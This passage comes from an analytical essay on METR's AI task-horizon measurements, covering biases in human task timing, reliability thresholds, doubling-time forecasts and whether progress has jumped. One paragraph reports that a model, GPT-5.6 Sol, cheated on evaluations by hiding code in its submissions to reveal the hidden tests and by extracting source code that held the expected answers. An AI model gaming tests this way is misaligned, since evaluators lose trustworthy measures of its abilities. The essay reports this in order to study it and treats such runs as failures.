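Another objection is that a task's measured length depends on who is timed doing it. Kwa admits that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the people METR hired. Familiarity with the code matters even more. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some repair jobs from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. On jobs like these, a task that takes a newcomer 12 hours would take a maintainer about 40 minutes to two and a half hours.

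METR replies that it intends to measure newcomers. Agents also start without having worked on the project, and on the repair jobs they did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. The comparison between an agent and a freelancer is fair, but anyone who says that an agent "does a day's work" should specify that the work would take a newcomer a day.

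Hourly pay could also inflate the human completion times, because people paid by the hour have little reason to hurry. METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible, but that may not remove the incentive to work slowly. If everyone took longer by the same factor, all the horizons would be too long by that factor.

For the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, METR calculated human times from successful attempts only, whereas an agent's failures count against it. People succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, or 51%, so METR left out the other 272. If one person finishes a task in three hours and two others abandon it after six, METR records it as a three-hour task.

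Leaving out failed human attempts biases agents' measured horizons downward. A failed six-hour attempt suggests that the task takes most people more than six hours, so including it would raise the estimate of the task's length, and with it the horizon of any agent that can do the task. Kwa defends leaving these attempts out, arguing that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length.

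*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on LessWrong in late November, quantifies these problems. METR treats each human time as exact. Treating the times as uncertain widens the intervals around the horizons by 14%, and accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. The largest effect would come from a consistent bias in the human times. If METR's people were all faster or slower than they should have been, by as much as individuals typically differ from one another, every horizon would shift up or down by a factor of 2.3.

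The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A constant error in the human times would not change it at all. If all the times are too long by a factor $c$, the fit gives $ch$ instead of $h$ for every model. Since $\log(ch) = \log c + \log h$, the whole trend moves up by $\log c$ and its slope doesn't change.

If a threshold stays at a fixed number of hours, an error of a factor of 2.3 in the horizons shifts the date when agents cross it by $\log_2 2.3$, or about 1.2 doubling times. Finding out when agents passed eight hours therefore requires accurate task timings from METR, even though timing errors mostly don't affect estimates of how fast agents are improving.

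An error that grows with task length would be worse because it would distort the trend. For example, METR might have recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and has asked METR for the data. Kwa expects the effect on the long-run trend to be small because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, or 13.3 doublings. If METR overestimates the length of its longest tasks by a factor of two, and the error shrinks steadily to zero for the shortest, the true range is 12.3 doublings and the true doubling time is only about 8% longer.

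The same error could distort measured growth much more over a shorter period. The horizon grew 6.5-fold between o3 and Opus 4.6, which is 2.7 doublings. If all of the overrating were in tasks longer than two hours, it alone could account for one of those doublings. Cunningham raises this worry about the missing human times, and Kwa accepts that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

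### Public and contrived tasks

A company could also lengthen its model's horizon by training on METR's tasks or similar ones. *How to game the METR plot* warned that a company might do this unintentionally, because the tasks' topics were public.

About 15% of the January suite was fully public, including all five of its RE-Bench tasks, although METR asked developers not to train on them. When METR left out the public tasks, most models' horizons changed by no more than 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench. On four of those tasks, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in between 0% and 50% of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%.

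Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in its own simple checks that the model had memorised them. The RE-Bench tasks involve making code run faster or a model learn better, and Opus 4.6 is generally good at this kind of optimisation. METR therefore suspects that the result was legitimate and just shows how much a few tasks can matter. That seems plausible, but it is an awkward defence because a handful of tasks of one type then accounted for almost five of the model's 12 hours.

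Nathan Witkin objects to the whole approach in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. People often share the graph as evidence that AI may soon replace much of the professional workforce, and he is responding to that use. METR's defenders often point out that other benchmarks show the same exponential pattern. Witkin replied in a later comment that those benchmarks share METR's faults, since many of their human completion times are guesses, their tasks are similarly unrealistic, and AI companies train hard for all of them. If the errors have a common source, agreement between the benchmarks is much weaker evidence of the trend than it seems.

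Kwa concedes much of this. Any task that a program can score can also be used to train models, and companies now train extensively on such tasks. To avoid overstating what agents can do in real work, METR would have to build scorable tasks that are more realistic than the companies' own, which he says is hard. METR also mostly builds tasks that models can't yet do but might manage in a year or two, so its tasks could favour the kinds of work in which progress is fastest.

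Some of these objections threaten the trend more than others. Unrealistic tasks and bad guesses could make every horizon too long without changing the doubling time much, provided they were equally bad throughout. Training could distort the trend itself, because companies have been doing more of it. If each generation of models has had more practice at scorable software tasks than the last, some of the growth in the horizon reflects that practice and won't carry over to other work. METR's private tasks are only a partial safeguard, because they stop a company from training on the exact questions but not on thousands of similar ones.

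## Choosing a threshold and dating when it was crossed

A threshold on the task horizon combines a number of hours with a reliability level. Changing the reliability level can move the crossing date by a year.

### Choosing a reliability level

As Epoch AI points out, the length of task an agent can handle depends heavily on how reliable it has to be. METR publishes horizons at 50% and 80%, and reads both off the same fitted curve. To get the 80% horizon, set the predicted chance of success to 0.8, which means odds of four to one. On METR's curve, the logarithm of the odds is $\beta(\log h - \log t)$, so

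$$\beta \log\frac{h}{t_{80}} = \log 4, \qquad t_{80} = h \times 4^{-1/\beta}$$

With a slope $\beta$ of 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon $h$, and a shallower slope makes it shorter still. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones, which corresponds to slopes between 1 and about 0.77. The two horizons grew at almost the same speed, with doubling times of 204 and 207 days. A stricter reliability level therefore delays a crossing but hardly changes the pace of progress.

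The ratio varies between models, though. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, a tenfold difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from the following month, has horizons of 5 hours 50 minutes and 1 hour 30 minutes, a fourfold difference. Opus 4.6 is far ahead at 50% but behind at 80%, so the choice of success rate can change which model crosses a threshold first.

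Such comparisons need some caution because METR's curve has only two parameters, so the 80% horizon isn't a separate measurement. METR notes that if a model improves on tasks it rarely passes, the curve can flatten and the 80% horizon can fall. The choice of curve also has a large effect. In its analysis of modelling choices, METR (2026) found that reasonable alternatives raised the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%, while mostly lowering their 50% horizons.

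Neither the 50% nor the 80% horizon suits work in which mistakes are serious, but METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. The curve for Opus 4.6 gives a 99% horizon of 19 seconds, but there is very little evidence for that estimate because the curve fits poorly on very easy tasks. METR estimates that a proper measurement would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, of which an agent with a 99% success rate would fail only about three. The scoring would also have to be nearly perfect. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero. The tasks would also need to be very short, which METR says makes them harder to design and to time people on. METR expects horizons at stricter levels to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons do.

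In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a statistical model that lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. An 80% horizon can then be defined in two ways. The typical horizon, as Moss calls it, is the length at which an agent has an 80% chance of passing a task of average difficulty. The marginal horizon is the length at which the agent would pass 80% of tasks picked at random.

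Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success on a one-hour task of average difficulty, 97% on an easier one and 35% on one that is harder by the same amount. Its average success rate on the easier and harder tasks is only 66%, because a rate of 80% can fall much further than it can rise. A rate of 50% can rise as far as it can fall, so the two horizons agree at that threshold.

Moss found that the typical and marginal horizons differed by roughly a factor of ten at 80% success. The gap was even wider for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, which had a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal horizon of 48 seconds. METR's figure was 15 minutes. Moss argued that the marginal horizon is what matters to someone handing over a task, and concluded that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long.

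In the comments, Thomas Kwa of METR replied that METR fits its curve to all the tasks at each length, including the unusually hard ones, so its figures are already closer to marginal horizons. Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had overestimated how much difficulty varies by including tasks whose human times were guesses. Moss accepted that METR's figures weren't typical horizons, but maintained that the shorter estimates follow if one takes the human times at face value.

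Barry's explanation is plausible, because a wrong guess about a task's length looks just like unusual difficulty. But the competing estimates range from a tenth of METR's figures to twice those figures, so anyone who sets a threshold at 80% should expect a much less certain date than at 50%.

A stricter user might want an agent that succeeds every time. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of METR's data, which estimates the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding in four runs out of four. This horizon was 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary one on METR's original tasks and 2.39 times shorter on the January 2026 suite. If each run succeeded independently with the probability given by METR's curve, it would need an 84% chance of success, and the horizon would be about five to nine times shorter. The actual reduction is smaller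 because an agent that passes a task once usually passes it again.

### Turning a threshold into a date

If the best horizon was $h_0$ at time $T_0$ and doubles every $d$ months, it reaches a threshold of $\theta$ at

$$T = T_0 + d \times \log_2(\theta/h_0)$$

For OpenAI's agent stage, the lowest sensible reading of "several days" is three working days, or 24 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour in February 2025. Getting from one hour to 24 takes $\log_2 24 \approx 4.6$ doublings, and the date depends on which of METR's doubling times one uses:

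| Doubling time | Basis | Time needed | Predicted crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Models from 2019 to 2025, original suite | 32 months | October 2027 |
| 4.3 months | Models since 2023, January 2026 suite | 20 months | October 2026 |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 update | 17 months | July 2026 |

Kinniment and colleagues put the time horizons of the best public models at up to 27 hours by November 2026. The seven-month doubling time therefore predicts the crossing almost a year too late. The 4.3-month figure predicted the crossing well, and it was a real forecast because METR published it in January 2026, when the longest horizon was around six hours. The 3.6-month figure deserves less credit because it comes from the same update as the 27-hour measurement.

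The formula also shows how much a stricter reliability level delays the crossing. An agent whose 80% horizon is 24 hours has a 50% horizon of $24 \times 4^{1/\beta}$ hours, so requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% adds $\log_2 4^{1/\beta} = 2/\beta$ doublings. If 80% horizons are one-fifth as long as 50% horizons, that is about 2.3 doublings, or 16 more months at the seven-month doubling time, ten at 4.3 months and eight at 3.6. With the shallow slope of Opus 4.6, it would be 3.4 doublings.

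### Crossing dates so far

The crossing dates below use METR's published horizons for its January 2026 suite, except the date for the 24-hour crossing at 50%, which is based on the newer tasks of November 2026.

| Threshold | First model at 50% | First model at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 (11 min) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 (10 min) |
| 1 hour | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 (1 h) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 (1 h 10 min) |
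| 8 hours | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 (12 h) | None on this suite (longest: Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026, 3 h 6 min) |
| 24 hours | By November 2026 (up to 27 h, newer tasks) | None on this suite |

Models reached a one-hour task horizon at 80% reliability a year after they reached it at 50%. The formula predicts a gap of about ten months for a 4.3-month doubling time. So, on the same data, whether agents could do an hour's work in 2025 depends on the reliability required.

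The 10-minute crossing means the least. It falls in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI, and they think a jump from four minutes to 15 may be a very small improvement. GPT-4 had a horizon of four minutes in March 2023. AI therefore improved less in the fifteen months between GPT-4 and the crossing than the near-tripling of the horizon suggests.

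The date when a model first crossed the one-hour threshold depends on the task suite. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored 56 minutes on METR's original tasks and 60 on the January suite, which replaced some of them. On the original tasks, the first model to cross was OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. The two-month difference hardly matters for a forecast, but a regulation or company policy that took effect at one hour would have applied to Claude 3.7 Sonnet only if it used the January suite.

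The change of suite also affected models unevenly. According to METR (2026), which introduced the January suite, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Combining a starting horizon from one suite with a crossing date from another can therefore give a misleading rate of progress.

The eight-hour date is less certain. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model may not have reached eight hours. Leaving out the public tasks or correcting for errors in the human times would bring its estimated horizon below eight hours. The crossing would then move to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, which METR says likely has a horizon of at least 16 hours. But the interval for Opus 4.5 extends to 12 hours, so the crossing could have come as early as November 2025. METR had also timed people on only five of the suite's 31 tasks of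 eight hours or more.

At 24 hours, the treatment of cheating matters more than the fit. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated its horizon under three rules:

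| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

GPT-5.6 Sol falls short of 24 hours under the first rule but passes under the other two. METR doesn't regard any of the three results as a robust measurement, and other evidence led it to think the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. A test of acting on a user's behalf has to exclude unauthorised actions, so the first rule is the right one for the agent stage, and GPT-5.6 Sol shouldn't count as the first model to cross the threshold.

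The November measurement was 27 hours, only an eighth above 24. If the newer tasks overstate the horizon by a factor of two, the best models' actual horizon was 13.5 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, they would cross 24 hours in about February 2027.

These dates also cover only the models METR has tested. METR warns that its page isn't a complete record of the most capable models, and lists Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among those it has no time horizon for. An untested model may have crossed a threshold before the one in the table. Developers also have models before they announce them, so the ability existed before the release date.

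### How errors and choices move the date

If a horizon is wrong by a factor of $k$, the crossing date is wrong by $d \times \log_2 k$. The same formula applies when somebody changes the definition of the threshold, so errors and choices can go side by side. These are the delays for a doubling time of 4.3 months:

| Change | Factor | Doublings | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different reasonable curve shortens the horizon by 35% | 1.5 | 0.6 | 3 months |
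| The human times are all too long | 2.3 | 1.2 | 5 months |
| Four runs must all succeed | 2.4 | 1.3 | 5 months |
| "Several days" means 72 hours instead of 24 | 3 | 1.6 | 7 months |
| 80% reliability instead of 50% | 5 | 2.3 | 10 months |
| Moss's marginal 80% horizon instead of the typical one | 10 | 3.3 | 14 months |

The 2.3 in the second row is ErnestScribbler's estimate of the effect of a consistent bias in the human times, though such a bias could equally make the date earlier. Most of the larger delays come from how success is defined. More accurate timing of people would resolve the uncertainty in the second row, but no measurement can determine whether "several days" means 24 hours or 72.

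Exponential growth keeps these delays fairly short. A tenfold measurement error moves the date by little more than a year. If the doubling time were seven months, the same error would move it by almost two years.

Forecasts are also uncertain because any error in the doubling time adds up over every doubling. METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for its 131-day figure, so the 4.6 doublings from one hour to 24 would take between 16 and 24 months. The starting point is uncertain too. The interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 32 to 106 minutes, which moves the forecast date by up to four months in either direction.

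Cotra's January guess of 24 hours for the end of 2026 had a similar spread, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. That range covers 1.4 doublings, or six months of progress at a 4.3-month doubling time. This was a fairly confident forecast for less than a year ahead.

### Two thresholds in use

Anthropic once included a task-horizon threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities. The 2024 version had a checkpoint for models that could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. The checkpoint was meant to give early warning of AI that could automate AI research.

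On METR's January suite at 50% reliability, o3 reached two hours (121 minutes) in April 2025, and Opus 4.6 passed eight hours, the top of the checkpoint's range, ten months later in February 2026. At 80% reliability, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model past two hours, in April 2026, and no model reached eight hours on that suite. The checkpoint refers to "a wide range" of tasks but doesn't specify a success rate, so on METR's figures models crossed its lower end in either April 2025 or April 2026, depending on the reliability chosen.

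A range is still a sensible choice for an early warning. Two to eight hours spans two doublings, which is about the size of the error in a single model's horizon, so a single threshold of four hours would have implied false precision. The checkpoint's weakness was that it didn't specify a reliability level, so a developer could choose one after seeing the results.

The AI Futures Project uses a much higher threshold. Its timelines model forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can take over the programming at an AI company. The forecast relies partly on the task horizon such a system would need. Moss takes this to be 125 years of human work and computes when METR's trend would reach it.

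Four growth curves fitted METR's data about equally well but gave very different dates. With steady exponential growth, Moss expected the best models to reach a one-month horizon around September 2028 and a 125-year horizon around July 2032. With a curve that bends upward, the dates were November 2027 and December 2029. The two forecasts differ by ten months at the lower threshold and by over two and a half years at the higher one. With a curve that levels off, models almost never reached either threshold. Kwa doubted that all of these shapes would fit the older data from 2019 onwards, but Moss got similar results after refitting them with the older models included.

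The parameter that could move the AI Futures Project's automated coder from 2028 to 2050, in the version that Kwa discussed, is called the "doubling difficulty growth factor". A stripped-down calculation explains why it matters so much. Suppose each doubling takes $r$ times as long as the one before, and the first takes $d$ months. Then $n$ doublings take

$$d \times \frac{1 - r^n}{1 - r}$$

months, or simply $dn$ if $r$ is 1. With 167 working hours to the month, as METR counts them, 125 years is about 250,000 hours. That is 13.2 doublings from 27 hours. Starting in November 2026 with a first doubling of 3.6 months gives these dates:

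| Each doubling takes | 125-year horizon reached |
|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | Spring 2034 |
| As long as the last | Autumn 2030 |
| 10% less time than the last | Early 2029 |
| 20% less time than the last | Spring 2028 |

Nobody can yet tell these cases apart with much confidence, because a 10% change per doubling is small compared with the errors in the horizons. The difference matters far less for a low threshold. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the wait shortens by a sixth over the 4.6 doublings from one hour to 24, and by more than two fifths over 13.2 doublings. The agent stage, if it means a few days of work, is close enough to date from the trend. For an automated coder defined by a 125-year horizon, the date mostly reflects the forecaster's opinion about how the doubling time will change.

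METR accepts that there is a good argument for some upward bend in the trend. An AGI should be able to complete tasks of any length that people can, so its horizon would be infinite, and steady doubling never reaches infinity. But we can't infer from this when the bend begins or how sharp it is.

The AI Futures Project has since relied less on the horizon. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. Their main evidence was an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research at one company. This milestone is more demanding than an automated coder, yet the new date is earlier than the entire 2028-to-2050 range. The date can therefore depend heavily on the evidence a forecaster starts from.

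### Where delegation pays

Every threshold so far has been a round number, though some match a recognisable kind of work. According to Kwa and colleagues, for example, ten-minute tasks include the easiest meaningful steps of a real software project, such as configuring a common open-source package. It is still unclear whether anyone would want to give such tasks to an agent that fails half the time.

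A better candidate is the point at which handing a task to an agent saves the user time. Suppose a task would take the user $t$ minutes, writing the instructions takes $s$ minutes, and checking the result takes a fraction $v$ of $t$. The user catches every failure and then does the task from scratch. With a success rate of $p$, delegating costs $s + vt + (1-p)t$ minutes on average. This is less than $t$ when

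$$p > v + \frac{s}{t}$$

The break-even success rate is therefore roughly the time spent checking the agent's work and writing its instructions, divided by the time the task would take without the agent. If checking takes half as long as doing the task and the instructions take little time, the agent needs a success rate slightly above 50%. METR's headline level of 50% is about right for this kind of job, though it can look arbitrary.

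If instructions take ten minutes and checking takes half as long as the task, Opus 4.6's fitted curve implies that delegation is worthwhile for tasks between about 27 minutes and 11 hours. Shorter tasks aren't worth explaining, and the agent fails too often on longer ones. If checking takes only a quarter as long as the task, the range widens to between 15 minutes and roughly 75 hours, although the upper end is far beyond any task METR had used.

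If there is no way to check the work and each mistake costs 50 times as much as doing the task by hand, delegating it is worthwhile only if the success rate is above 98%, which is also the level METR gives for such work. On the curve for Opus 4.6, 98% corresponds to tasks of about one minute. The same model can therefore be worth using for a day of programming but not for paying a few invoices.

This threshold has a reason behind it, but it varies by job and even by user. It also requires data that horizon measurements don't contain. METR says that estimating time saved from a horizon would require recording how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking output and doing parts of the work themselves. METR suggests using logs from programming tools or screen recordings. The time lost to waiting is especially hard to estimate because, as METR's *Progress Report* (2026) notes, many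 developers now run several agents on different tasks at once and may lose almost no time waiting for any one of them.

The calculation lets users judge the threshold for OpenAI's agent stage by whether delegating work saves them time. Opus 4.6 has a predicted success rate of about 40% on tasks that take a person 24 hours, or three working days. If the curve holds for tasks that long, delegating one to Opus 4.6 would already have saved time in February 2026 for someone who could check the result in a little over one day. For someone who needed two days to check it, the success rate would have to rise to about 67%, which would take roughly another 2.7 doublings, or a year at the 4.3-month rate. Better ways of checking an agent's work can therefore bring the agent stage forward by as much as a year of progress in the models would.

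## Checking the record for a jump

The crossing dates shift by a year depending on the reliability level, as the threshold model predicts. Someone who believes in stages could reply that the cut-offs were in the wrong places, and that the record contains a real break where a better cut-off could be placed. A break could take three forms. The horizon could rise suddenly, putting one model far ahead of the trend. The growth rate could change permanently. Or the horizon could grow without limit, because an agent can now handle tasks of any length.

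### Sudden rises

The horizon always goes up in steps because companies release models every few months. A step counts as a jump only if it is much larger than the trend predicts for the time that has passed and too large to be a measurement error.

The best recent candidate is the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. The horizon went from about five hours to about 12 in two and a half months, as Cotra noted at the time. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, it should have reached

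$$5 \times 2^{2.5/4.3} \approx 7.5 \text{ hours}$$

so Opus 4.6 was 60% ahead of the trend. But 7.5 hours is well within METR's interval for the model, which starts at 5.3 hours. Without the public tasks, its horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes, which is almost exactly on the trend. A few optimisation tasks could therefore account for the whole jump.

o3 was also ahead. Kwa and colleagues found that it lay above their 2019–2025 trend with a p-value of 0.006, meaning that chance alone would rarely put a model so far off the line. Later models didn't fall back towards that line, so o3 looks more like an early sign of faster growth than an isolated leap.

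Conditions in 2025 favored a jump. AI companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts, and finished several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. That August, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by then. GPT-5, which had just come out, had a horizon of a little over two hours. He concluded that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps.

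The earlier step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is better evidence for a discrete stage. GPT-3.5 passed 95% of the tasks that take a person up to 30 seconds, but only 1% of the main collection of longer tasks, which start at one minute. GPT-4, released about a year later, passed 23% of the longer ones. Kwa and colleagues observed that the still older GPT-3 often couldn't write a tool command in the right format, even after being reminded of the format. A model with this problem fails nearly every task that requires tools, even if it has the relevant knowledge. So there may have been a fairly abrupt change around 2023, but it fits the tool test for an agent rather than the "several days" in the press description.

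Even this step is modest on the horizon scale. GPT-3.5's horizon, estimated from its success rates, was between 30 seconds and a minute, and GPT-4's was about five minutes on the same tasks. That is roughly two and a half to three and a half doublings in a year, compared with 1.7 on the long-run trend. The step also falls where the suite switches from very short single-step tasks to longer ones that need tools. Kwa and colleagues noticed a sudden change in success rates at this boundary, so some of the rise probably comes from the change in task type.

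Steady growth in the horizon also means that agents improve slowly at tasks of any one length. Going from 10% success to 90% multiplies the odds of success by 81, from one to nine to nine to one. Each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds by $2^\beta$, where $\beta$ is the slope of METR's curve, so the change takes

$$\frac{\log_2 81}{\beta} \approx \frac{6.3}{\beta}$$

doublings. With a slope of 1 and a doubling time of 4.3 months, that is a little over two years. With the shallower slope of Opus 4.6, it is almost four. A single task can change much faster, because an agent tends to pass a given task every time or never. Someone who cares mainly about one job may therefore see agents become useful overnight when a new model comes out, even though the average over similar jobs has barely moved.

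### Changes in the growth rate

Kwa and colleagues compared linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth in the time horizon of models released up to early 2025. In linear growth, the horizon gains the same number of minutes every year. In exponential growth, it doubles at a constant interval. In hyperbolic growth, it rises so sharply that it becomes infinite on a definite date.

The exponential fitted very well, while the straight line and the hyperbola fitted poorly. By a rough calculation, the horizon doubled nearly 12 times in about six years, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3. A straight line between those points would put the horizon above an hour when GPT-4 came out in March 2023, but it was about five minutes. On a simple hyperbola, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the first would have taken three years and the last less than a day. METR also rejects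 a logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off, because the horizon shows no sign of slowing. Without such a sign, small differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

A good exponential fit doesn't rule out a bend, though. Kwa and colleagues report that their curve explains at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, but when the data span more than three orders of magnitude, a line can do that and still miss a change of speed near the end. The doubling time depends on which models and tasks go into the fit:

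| Models included | Task suite | Doubling time (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | Original | 207 days (166 to 240) |
| 2019 to late 2025 | Original | 196 days (162 to 223) |
| 2023 to late 2025 | Original | 165 days (129 to 211) |
| 2023 to late 2025 | January 2026 | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| 2024 to late 2025 | Original | 109 days |
| 2024 to late 2025 | January 2026 | 89 days |
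| November 2026 update | November 2026 | About 3.6 months |

More than half of the difference between the 196-day and 131-day doubling times comes from the change of tasks, so the two figures alone don't show that progress sped up by half after 2023. Leaving out the older models shortened the doubling time by 31 days, and switching to the new task suite shortened it by another 34. When METR refitted the whole period with the new suite's results, it got 196 days again, because it had to reuse the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which set the early end of the trend line.

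The speed-up since 2024 is more convincing, because it appears on both suites and cuts the doubling time by about a third on each. Mistakes in the human times are unlikely to have caused it, since ErnestScribbler found that changing those times hardly affects the doubling time. But the fits for these short periods use very few models. Kwa and colleagues had only seven for 2024 and early 2025, and recommended a formal test for a change of slope if the faster growth continued.

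Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) comes close to such a test. It looks for acceleration around the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI used four measures of capability: its own index of general performance, METR's task horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark. It fitted eight curves to the early part of each record, checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. This is a fairer comparison than asking which curve best fits the whole record, because a flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly.

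On three of the four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. For the horizon, Epoch AI used a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means a constant doubling time. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the record is also compatible with growth that speeds up gradually, without a jump.

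WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, as a single line fitted its results best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on working under such restrictions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a break. The three measures on which progress did speed up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and companies can easily train models on these tasks.

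The initial jump that Epoch AI found is a gap between two fitted lines, and it is hard to see in the horizon of the best model available at the time. On METR's original tasks, the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, had a horizon of 29 minutes in October 2024. The reasoning model o1 reached 39 minutes that December, an increase of about a third.

The faster growth is better evidence for a break, but whether it amounts to a new stage is debatable. The case for a new stage is that several measures show the change at about the same time, as the stage model predicts, and nobody had to choose a cut-off in hours to find it. Kwa and colleagues also suggest a cause related to agency: since 2024, researchers may have been training models specifically to take many actions in sequence towards a goal.

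One argument against this is that the horizon at the time was under an hour, far short of several days. An agent just after the break could do little that an agent just before it couldn't, but improvements began to arrive faster. If the break marks a stage on OpenAI's ladder, it fits the second, reasoners, better than the third, agents. The new rate also may not last. Kwa and colleagues think training for agency is more likely than not to speed up the long-run trend, but they allow that the easiest gains may come first and that growth could then slow again.

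There may have been another break in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models have been gaining on AECI, a benchmark score. METR thought AI was probably responsible for much of the speed-up, which would mean the models were helping to improve their successors, but it had no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

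The published scores don't show whether this was a jump or a change of slope. METR had argued against a jump as the only explanation. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways. dprkay suspected a substantial jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a moderate acceleration, and found that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fit the scores quite well. If that is right, part of the apparent acceleration came from building a bigger kind of model. A company can produce such a jump at any point on the curve, so it wouldn't mark a discrete stage.

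### How the scale can create or hide a jump

All these comparisons assume that the hours on the vertical axis are accurate. Kwa and colleagues showed how much this assumption matters when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair jobs from open-source software projects. From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the horizon rose about sixfold on METR's own tasks but more than sixtyfold on SWE-bench Verified, from 50 seconds to 51 minutes.

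Bad estimates of the human times are a likely reason. Annotators had guessed how long each repair would take an engineer who already knew the code a little. Kwa and colleagues converted the shortest category, "under 15 minutes", into 3.9 minutes. When they paid people to do four of these repairs, the repairs took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Weak models mostly pass easy tasks, so underestimating the times for easy tasks makes weak models look weaker than they are and later progress look faster. The estimated doubling time was around 70 days, about half the 143 days estimated from METR's tasks for models from the same year.

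The scale can mislead even when every human completion time is correct. Nguyen and Fithian found that among tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. To check their curve, they repeatedly set aside a fifth of the task families and used the curve to predict the results on those. It predicted them more accurately than a straight line did on all 12 of their measures.

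Nguyen and Fithian's curve implies a jump in time horizon that METR's graph doesn't show. Where difficulty barely rises with task length, a slightly better model can handle tasks many times as long, so its horizon jumps. A model with a four-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon had similar success rates at every length Nguyen and Fithian checked, from 15 seconds to 16 hours. METR's method has no stretch where difficulty is nearly flat, so its graph is smooth. That graph is the better guide to ability, since Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores follow it almost perfectly, and the jump in horizon doesn't reflect a jump in the models' ability.

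Pass-or-fail scoring can create a false jump in another way. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo examined reports that language models suddenly acquire new abilities once they are large enough. They argued that the suddenness often comes from the scoring. Suppose an answer has 100 parts, all of which must be right, and the model gets each part right with probability $q$. It then passes with probability $q^{100}$:

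| Success on each part | Chance of passing a 100-part test | Length passed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 14 parts |
| 99% | 37% | 69 parts |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 parts |

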